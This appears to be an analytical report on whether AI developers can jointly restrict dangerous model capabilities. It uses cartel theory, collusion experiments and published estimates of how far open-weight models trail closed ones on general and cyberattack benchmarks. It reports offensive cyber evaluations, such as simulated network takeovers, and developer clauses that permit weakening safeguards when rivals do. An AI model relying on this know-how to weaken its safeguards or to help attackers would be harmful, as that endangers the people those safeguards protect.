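Iwan Bos and Joseph Harrington (2010) studied cartels among firms of different sizes. According to the summary of their model in Gomez-Martinez's *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms* (2017), patient firms can reach an outcome in which all those above a certain capacity join the cartel, and all those below it stay outside and undercut the cartel. His own version shows why this can last. Suppose 100 customers each want one unit, and three big firms can serve 60 customers each while two small firms can serve 35 each. The small firms charge slightly less than the cartel and sell out,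 which leaves 30 customers for the big firms to share at the high price. A big firm stays in the cartel because quitting would raise the capacity outside it to 130, more than the whole market needs, and the price would collapse. A small firm stays out because its sales would fall from 35 to about 11 if it joined.

All this holds only if the outsiders cannot serve the whole market. The European copper-tube cartel lasted 13 years with about a quarter of production outside it.

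Outsiders often gain more from a cartel than its members do. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2018), in *On the Difficulty of Collusion*, modelled a cartel facing one outsider with lower costs. If the cartel has five members whose unit cost is a tenth of the highest price any customer would pay, and the outsider has no costs, then by their formulas the cartel raises each member's yearly profit by 9% and the outsider's by 193%. If restrictions on AI models leave willing customers unserved, the supplier that stayed out of the regime can sell to them.

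### Where the cartel analogy breaks down

A cartel can tolerate a small outsider because the outsider runs out of copper or factory space. Someone who copies a model's weights is limited only by computing hardware. Hosting companies can add machines as demand grows, and an attacker needs only enough for his own purposes. In the example with 100 customers, the outsider could serve all of them, so the members would have none left to share. The harm also doesn't depend on the outsider's market share, because a criminal who downloads an unpopular model has the same capability as one who downloads a popular one.

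Irreversibility also weakens punishment. Cartel members can raise their prices again after a price war, and they put up with the war because they expect high profits afterwards. If Anthropic and OpenAI retaliated against an open-weight release by dropping their own restrictions, they might take customers from the defector, but they couldn't undo the release. Ivaldi and colleagues say a punishment deters only if it hurts the defector enough and the others are willing to carry it out. Willingness is easy to meet here, since rivals may want to drop their restrictions once the capability is out. But it is doubtful that retaliation would do enough harm to a company that gives its model away, and L could then be as long as the model's commercial life. A closed supplier that abandons vetting is closer to an ordinary cartel cheat, because it can reinstate the checks and rivals can still win back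 the customers it took.

Cartel members raise their profits by restricting sales. A controlled-access regime turns customers away, often without raising the price, as with Mythos 5.2. So a supplier may earn less under the restriction than it would if everybody sold freely (P is above C). It could also earn more if open competition would drive prices down to cost. Outsiders can't tell which applies without the suppliers' accounts, so an assessor shouldn't assume that shared profit keeps the suppliers in the regime.

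The analogy fails most clearly for suppliers with no restricted business. If s is 0, staying requires δ^L to be at least 1, which is impossible for any positive L. The formula assumes that a defector captures the whole market, but for these suppliers any gain is enough to make leaving worthwhile, including new users, prestige or customers for a paid version. Moonshot and Z.ai both publish weights, and neither is known to earn anything from selling vetted access to a dangerous capability. Judged on profit alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could plausibly maintain a restriction among themselves, since three equal firms meet the condition for staying at a δ of 0.9 even if a defector would profit for three years. Adding two suppliers with no restricted business would break the regime, however patient those two are.

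### What safety and liability are worth

So far the suppliers care only about profit. Some clearly care about other things too. Let m stand for the yearly value that a supplier places on keeping the restriction, measured like s as a fraction of the whole market's profit. It includes concern about the harm a release could do, fear of lawsuits and the trust of customers, minus the cost of running the safeguards. If leaving forfeits m for good, staying pays when

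**δ^L ≥ 1 − s − m.**

A modest m greatly increases the number of suppliers that can all prefer to stay. If δ is 0.9 and L is one year, s and m must add up to at least 10%. Ten equal firms can meet that condition when m is zero, and twenty can when m is 5%. When m is 10%, the number of suppliers no longer matters, because even one with no market share prefers to stay. If L is two years, the limit is 5 firms when m is zero, 7 when it is 5%, and 11 when it is 10%, and a supplier with no share needs an m of 19%.

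The same formula can include a supplier's fear of a single large loss if the expected loss is multiplied by 1 − δ. Suppose a supplier that releases a dangerous model faces a 5% risk that a court will order it to pay ten times the market's yearly profit. The expected loss is half the market's yearly profit, so when 1 − δ is 0.1, m is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

There is evidence that m is well above zero for some suppliers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that cared only about this year's sales would be unlikely to do that. Restraint also has disadvantages for the supplier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the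 Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing power. OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

This helps little if the concern is unevenly spread, because the supplier with the lowest total of s and m decides the outcome. A high m at Anthropic can't make up for a low one elsewhere. A supplier may even have a negative m if it, or its government, sees open release as a good in itself. The value of m is also hard to observe, because a company that intends to defect has a strong incentive to sound responsible until it does. And a supplier with a high m can still release a dangerous model by mistake.

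A further weakness is that m depends on what the other suppliers do. While every supplier holds back, each can believe that its restraint keeps a weapon out of criminals' hands. Once somebody releases an equivalent, much of that reason for restraint disappears. Fear of liability may last longer. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare AI developers with five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, when exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without it, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable. A developer that installed safeguards against a danger it recognised, then weakened them because a rival did, would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

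### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals

Several developers have written this dependence on others into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025 judged risk partly by what competitors had released. In game theory, these clauses are called conditional strategies, since a developer keeps the restriction while others do and reconsiders when one of them stops.

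| Developer and version | What has to happen | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that area, subject to conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025, since replaced | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards, admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
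| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities | Adjust the recommended level of security for its own model |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta's model is no longer the only one that makes a given catastrophe possible | Treat the model as below its critical threshold |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and announce the change publicly. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but was still using it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to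 the framework's April 2025 update. Four weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its newer practices.

A clause in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", but the company replaced the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still in force in December, deals with rivals in a separate appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a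 research centre in London, said it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 version is less specific about what the company would do, but equally clear about the reasoning. It describes certain safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Under Meta's test, the company's own model doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack that a rival's model already makes possible, so Meta wouldn't need to decide to relax anything.

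The clauses could deter a closed supplier with a large business to protect. If OpenAI stopped vetting users, it would have to expect Anthropic and Google to follow and win back part of its gains. The clauses hardly deter a company that publishes its weights, since it has no vetted sales for rivals to take, and they let those rivals follow it. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but that requires little when the other developer has published a model whose refusals anyone can train away.

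A supplier that follows another in leaving the regime adds harm even though an attacker needs only one unrestricted supplier, for three reasons that Williams and colleagues describe. A terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous and may just use the best-known one. Downloading and running an open model takes more skill than opening an account with a familiar company. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either alone. If Z.ai released an equivalent of Mythos and OpenAI then relaxed its own rules, more people would be able to attack, and some of them would be more capable.

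Developers can also invoke the clauses by mistake, much as bad luck sets off a price war in Green and Porter's model. A developer has to judge how capable a rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, often from press releases and test scores that can't be compared. Williams and colleagues expect the errors to be self-serving, because a company under competitive pressure is inclined to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards. A developer that has only loosened the filters on a closed model can tighten them again when it discovers the error, but it can't take back weights it has published.

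## What experiments and cartel records show about group size

In theory, each extra supplier makes an agreement harder to keep because every member's share of the profit shrinks. Economists have tested this by paying people to play rival firms and by studying price cartels that authorities uncovered. In most of the experiments, smaller groups cooperate more. But in some, the effect of group size weakens or disappears once the players can talk or the researchers hold incentives constant. The effect hardly shows up in the records of real cartels.

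### Two are few and four are many

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler published the best-known of these experiments in 2004 as *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*. In groups of two to five, each participant ran a firm and repeatedly chose how much to produce. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

Three benchmarks help to interpret the results. Firms that act together as a monopolist produce 49.5 units in total, however many firms there are. If each firm instead maximises its own profit given what the others produce, total output is 66 units with two firms and 79.2 with four, which is the Nash equilibrium. If competition pushes the price down to cost, total output is 99 units.

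Pairs produced less than the equilibrium amount, so they were colluding to some extent without any agreement. Groups of four or more produced about that amount or even more, which means they weren't colluding.

### Letting the players talk

Firms in a cartel can talk to each other. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, used the same market to test how much that matters. They put 180 people into groups of two, four or six for 24 rounds. Half the groups could exchange typed messages for a minute before the first round and for 30 seconds before each later one. In the table, "perfect collusion" means every firm in the group chose an output within one unit of its share of the monopoly amount.

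| Firms | Nash equilibrium output | Actual output, no messages | Actual output, messages | Rounds of perfect collusion, no messages | Rounds of perfect collusion, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0 | 57.7 | 49.7 | 23% | 63% |
| 4 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 48.0 | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | 84.9 | 89.6 | 54.1 | 0% | 49% |

The groups without messages repeated the 2004 pattern. With messages, output was close to the monopoly level of 49.5 at every group size, and the number of firms had no statistically significant effect on it. Large groups therefore gained the most from messaging, which raised profit per firm by 7% in pairs, 54% in groups of four and 133% in groups of six.

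The result for six firms rests on only six groups that could talk, and they reached perfect collusion less often than the smaller groups did. An earlier experiment by Fonseca and Normann, in which the firms set prices instead of output, is also less encouraging, because collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, even though the players could talk. A firm that undercut the rest left them with no profit for that round, which was more damage than a cheat did in the output game. A controlled-access regime is more like the price game because a single defector can undo what everybody else is protecting.

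### Holding the incentives constant

A bigger group usually changes the incentives as well as the number of people who have to cooperate. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of incentives from the effect of numbers. They measured the incentive to collude by dividing what a firm gains from full collusion by what it could gain from cheating on it. In their standard markets this ratio was 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four. They then designed markets where a firm's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total, which kept the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms. They also relabelled the choices so that the important ones didn't fall on round numbers, which people tend to pick anyway.

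The 360 participants played 20 rounds each. In the standard markets, pairs produced 102% of the equilibrium amount and groups of four produced 130%. In the redesigned markets, groups of two, three and four produced 98%, 99% and 100% of the equilibrium amount, and the differences weren't significant. Reversing the labels on the choices affected output more than group size did.

The paper attributes the earlier differences to incentives or labelling, not to the number of firms itself. But even the pairs in the redesigned markets barely colluded, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full collusion. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger group would have kept up cooperation that a smaller one had achieved.

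Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested this in a game where pairs did cooperate. Their 142 participants each played 21 games, in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could cooperate or defect at any moment, and each game lasted a minute on average. In the basic version, a player earned 14 if everyone cooperated, 10 if nobody did, 18 as the only defector and 6 as the only cooperator. These payoffs, and therefore the critical discount factor of 0.5, were the same for every group size. The players' actual discount factor, set by the chance that the game would continue, was above 0.99.

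Average cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. If only the critical discount factor mattered, group size should have made no difference. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as the session went on, but larger groups didn't. Groups of four or more almost never got everyone to cooperate at once.

The authors attribute the fall to strategic uncertainty, which is a player's doubt about what the others will do. The critical discount factor shows whether cooperation can last once everybody expects it, but it leaves out the risk of being the only one who cooperates. Suppose each of the other players is as likely to cooperate as to defect, and that anyone who starts by cooperating will defect for good after the first defection. Starting with cooperation is then the better bet if

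**δ ≥ (g + l) / (g + l + (1/2)^(N − 2)),**

where N is the number of players, g is the extra gain from being the only defector and l is the loss from being the only cooperator. Both are measured in units of what each player gains when everyone cooperates. In the basic version g and l are both 1, so the threshold is 0.67 for two players, 0.80 for three, 0.89 for four and 0.996 for nine. It rises because the chance that all the others cooperate falls from 1 in 2 for a pair to 1 in 256 for a group of nine.

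The players' discount factor was above the highest of these thresholds, and the large groups still failed. Bruttel's pricing games also suggest that people need cooperation to be clearly better than defecting, not just slightly better. In a version with a larger gain from defecting, cooperation was lower at every group size, and group size no longer had a significant effect. Hanaki and Masiliūnas may likewise have found no effect because there was little cooperation for a larger group to lose.

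Martinez-Martinez and Normann also let some participants choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. Cooperation was much lower than when the choice was all or nothing, although the researchers had expected that people might start cautiously and build up trust. This suggests that an arrangement may be harder to sustain if suppliers can loosen their safeguards a little at a time.

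### When everyone has to cooperate

In most of these games, a group that mostly cooperates still does fairly well. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter rule, closer to a controlled-access regime, in which one defection made the group fail. Each player earned $20 in a round if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. A player who defected while the others cooperated earned $29. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another.

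The paper calculates that a player in a pair should start by cooperating if the other player is at least 33% likely to cooperate. In a group of four, each of the other three has to be at least 69% likely to cooperate. Among experienced players, 50.3% of those in pairs cooperated in the first round, compared with 3.5% of those in groups of four.

A further treatment cut the reward for defecting from $29 to $21, only $1 more than a player earned by cooperating. This brought the required confidence in a group of four back down to 33%. After the first round, these groups cooperated about as much as pairs who could earn $29 by defecting. With ten players, the required confidence rose back to 69%, even with the $21 reward.

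Players cooperated far more when they could talk before the game. In one version, fewer than 1% started by cooperating when they couldn't communicate, compared with 95% when they could chat first. With chat, cooperation in later rounds was 80%. But when the chance of another round was set so that cooperation was barely worthwhile, chatting no longer helped. Communication can convince players that the others mean to cooperate, but it can't make up for a weak incentive.

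In some sessions the group size changed halfway through. Players kept their earlier habits for a while, and then cooperation moved towards the usual level for the new size. If a regime begins with two careful suppliers, regulators therefore shouldn't count on the pair's good record to sustain it after two more arrive.

The experiments provide less evidence about how patience affects collusion. In *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (2017), Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz reduced the value of later rounds at a rate of 11% in some of their two-firm markets, and output barely changed. Those pairs were hardly colluding to begin with, so there was little collusion for impatience to reduce.

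All these participants played for small sums, often less than €20, and many were students. The direction of the effects is more useful than the percentages, which can't be applied directly to companies with billions at stake.

### How long real cartels last

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010; final version 2011), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that US or European authorities caught since 1990. The cartels had 7.4 members on average, and the largest had 35. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven, and just under a tenth lasted two years or less.

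According to Feinberg and colleagues' summary of the published results, the number of members had no significant effect on cartel stability. Levenstein and Suslow also tested whether cartels became less stable above a critical number of members, an idea they took from Selten's dividing line of five firms, and found no significant difference there either.

How a cartel organised itself mattered more. Four-fifths of the cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. A third had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short of their quota, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels that carried out punishments were more likely to collapse, but a cartel in trouble has more cheating to punish, so punishment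 may not be the cause.

Almost 80% of the cartels ended because the authorities stepped in. About a sixth broke up earlier, either because members cheated or because outsiders grew. But the authorities can also step in because a member that no longer gains from the cartel confesses. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company, confessed to a cartel in the feed additive methionine but kept quiet about another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. The methylglucamine cartel was still profitable, and its two members controlled the whole world market.

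Levenstein and Suslow found that market interest rates had no effect on the stability of the 81 international cartels, although cartels were less stable when members were close to bankruptcy. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, their later study of more than 500 US cartels, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. This fits the theory that less patient firms, which value future profit less, are quicker to leave.

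### The cartels nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught. A cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention, so the average of 8.1 years is probably too high for cartels in general. But some cartels that were never caught may have lasted longer.

The missing cases also make it harder to judge the effect of group size. Ten firms that tried to form a cartel and failed at the first meeting would not be in the data. The large cartels in the data may therefore be unusually well organised, and Levenstein and Suslow note that many relied on a trade association. Two or three firms, meanwhile, may keep prices high without ever making an illegal agreement. Fonseca and colleagues make this point from their own results, in which pairs gained little from talking. The small cartels in the data may therefore come from markets where cooperation was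 unusually difficult. Both effects would hide a real disadvantage of large groups, so the lack of a significant effect among 81 cartels is weak evidence that group size doesn't matter.

### A cartel that left producers out

The European cartel in industrial copper tubes shows what good monitoring can achieve and why a cartel doesn't need every producer. It operated inside Cuproclima, a Swiss-based association that officially promoted a quality standard for air-conditioning and refrigeration tubes. The European Commission's decision, reproduced by LawPlayer, dates the cartel to spring 1988 at the latest. The three main producers, KME, Outokumpu and Wieland, held about 75–85% of the European market. Other significant producers included Feinrohren in Italy and Halcor in Greece.

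Levenstein and Suslow report that the members set target prices every autumn and met again in spring to check market shares and see whether everyone had complied. The members appointed a leader for each territory, who tracked visits to customers and told the others how contracts were developing. A member that secretly cut its prices would have had trouble hiding it for long.

The producers outside the cartel couldn't supply the whole market, and it lasted 13 years.

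An outsider that can keep expanding is much more dangerous. Chinese producers increased their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided their agreement was no longer viable.

### What carries over to AI suppliers

The number of suppliers matters mainly because it changes incentives, communication and monitoring, and because each new supplier is one more company that might not cooperate. The number alone doesn't show whether a regime will hold. With the payoffs in Boczoń and colleagues' first game, each of five suppliers would have to consider every other supplier at least 76% likely to cooperate, but 44% would be enough with the smaller temptation to defect.

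Communication could help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cooperate if each already gains by restricting access and mainly doubts that the others will restrict it too. It would do much less to hold back Moonshot or Z.ai if they gain more from publishing weights than from joining the regime. Monitoring would help most against a closed supplier that quietly relaxes its vetting, since an open-weight release is already public.

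A controlled-access regime cannot tolerate outsiders as a price cartel can, because factory capacity does not limit how widely an open-weight model can spread. The longevity of price cartels is therefore a poor guide to how long such a regime will last.

Average cooperation rates can mislead too, because a rate of 89% may mean that one supplier in nine has defected. How often everyone cooperates at once is a better measure for a controlled-access regime. In Martinez-Martinez and Normann's games, groups of four or more almost never did so.

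## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

A restriction will probably end when Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model good enough to replace the restricted one. How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Published estimates range from three to ten months. Part of that range reflects real variation, because open models are further behind at some tasks than at others. The rest comes from evaluators using "the gap" to refer to different measurements.

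### Reading the lag off two curves

The measurement starts with a capability scale. No single test separates the leading models for long, so evaluators pool many. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for comparing students who sat an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).**

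A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time with 400 more points. CAISI built the overall scale in its July 2026 report from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and fitted a separate scale for cyber ability.

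Next, the evaluator plots every model's score against its release date and draws two lines, one for the best closed score so far and one for the best open-weight score so far. Each line rises in steps because it changes only when a model beats the previous best score. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the gap in points. The horizontal distance is the lag, measured from an open-weight model's release back to the day when a closed model first scored at least as high.

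Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.1 scored no higher in November. The first closed model above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it was 5.0 months behind.

But Kimi K2.6 still scored almost two points below Gemini 3 Pro. If Google had restricted Gemini 3 Pro from the start, an assessor would have wanted to know how long an open model would take to match it. Kimi K3 matched it with a score of 155.5, and Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights by 27 July 2026, a little over eight months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. GLM-5.2 may have matched it in June, after seven months, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which scores slightly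 above Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index.

The same curves therefore give a lag of five months measured back from the open model and seven or eight months measured forward from the closed one. Evaluators nearly always publish the backward figure because they can calculate it on the day an open model comes out. A controlled-access regime needs the forward figure, which nobody knows until an open model has caught up with the closed one.

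### The published estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. It repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months and 8 points. It measured the lag on each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test for significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculating the scores each time. The closed model was not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

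This rule favors the open model, which can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as having caught up. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months. The eight-point gap also suggests a longer lag. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It also equals nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate of roughly 14 points a year.

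In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones on hacking alone. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which tested particular skills such as taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of someone technical with little security training, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

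AISI also ran long simulated attacks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", an attacker takes over a mock company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than seven months, outside AISI's overall result of "4 to 7 months".

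Even on the narrow tasks, it is a matter of judgement which closed model V4-Pro matches. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI's chart places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was eight and a half months older than V4-Pro, so the lag could be anywhere from five months to more than eight.

The most recent estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by six to seven months on a version of Epoch's index built for cyber ability.

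| Published | Evaluator | What it compared | Lag in months | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 | About 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 | 6 if the open model must score higher; 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tests of open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | Range across models and tests |
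| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 | 4 to 5 on narrow tasks; about 7 or more on long attacks |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 against the nearest US model | 6 overall, 4 in cyber | Ranges for scores, none for months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, research and office work by AI agents | 4.8 and 6 | Depends on the tests and models they chose |
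| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Range as published |

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla had also arrived at about four months.

These figures show no consistent trend. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while the general gap measured by Epoch widened slightly. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. By their measure, an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But they count only three eras and picked the benchmarks for each themselves, so there is very little evidence for assuming that the lag will halve again in the next era.

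### Why the estimates differ

The lag is longer on long attacks than on narrow tasks because long attacks require a model to follow a plan for hours, in addition to having hacking skill. On the long attack "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following its plan. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. They are also easier than real break-ins in one respect, because nobody is defending the network.

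Kimi K3 got further. In a joint test by the British and American institutes in July, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, describes a similar advance on another set of long attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of these by the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July. In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

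An average score can also hide the outcome that matters most. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but most of the points on that test are for intermediate steps. It did not take full control by running its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. If a regime exists to keep that ability from criminals, the 32% score overstates how close Kimi K3 had come to the closed models. The size of the gap can also depend on which skill is tested. By Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind it at exploiting them.

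Token budgets limit how long a model can work on a task, so a small budget hurts models that need many attempts. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set, each open model still matched the same closed ones, so the budget doesn't explain the lag there. CAISI allowed about 1 million tokens, counted by a weighted formula, on its hacking puzzles.

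Tests with equal token budgets, though, probably make open models look a little further behind than they are for an attacker with money to spend. A run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI estimated that it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could start about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help when a single success is enough. If Kimi K3 really completes the attack one time in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

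Poor hosting has the same effect. Many testers rent open models from hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can perform worse than the original without anybody noticing. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Small choices still affect scores. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied, and its ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. AISI says its lag figures probably underrate open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

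Unreleased closed models have the opposite effect, making the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January but keeps it internal, a rival sells an equally capable one in March, and an open model matches both in July. The published lag is four months, although the open developer was really six months behind. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days passed before it sold Fable. But defenders don't benefit from a closed model while they have no access to it, so an assessor should measure the lag from the date vetted defenders first get access, which for Mythos Preview was 7 April 2026.

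### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model on public test questions, or on close imitations of them, which inflates its score. If developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed ones, public tests understate how far open-weight models trail.

Some direct evidence suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag between open and closed models by almost half. In 2026, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. The analysis sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January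 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis includes about 110 such measurements.

The figure for private tests has several weaknesses, and most of them would exaggerate the lag:

- Some of the private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send questions through the companies' own interfaces to test closed models. Either could raise closed scores.
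- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, so bad hosting affects private tests most.
- All three tests in the "reasoning" category, where open models trail furthest, are private. The subject could explain the longer lag as well as the secrecy does.
- Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones. With more entries, a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.

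Claude Opus 4.7 decided which comparisons to trust when a benchmark had no result for an important model. The people in charge of the analysis overruled it only to include more data.

CAISI's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be well below even the older Opus 4.6. The tests differ in more than secrecy, so these results support the suspicion but don't confirm it. Similarly, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

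Results from even private tests can differ sharply from other evidence. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, from 2025, used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that open models still hadn't matched the o1 models after 11 months. Other estimates of the lag for roughly the same advance were 4.3 months on some thresholds and 8.5 months on Cloutier and colleagues' composite.

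Public tests probably understate the general lag, but "almost half" looks like the high end. Doubling the cyber estimates to correct for this would also be a mistake. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on both AISI's own tasks and CAISI's largely public ones, so there is no sign of the discrepancy in cyber, at least for that model.

### Which figure an assessor should use

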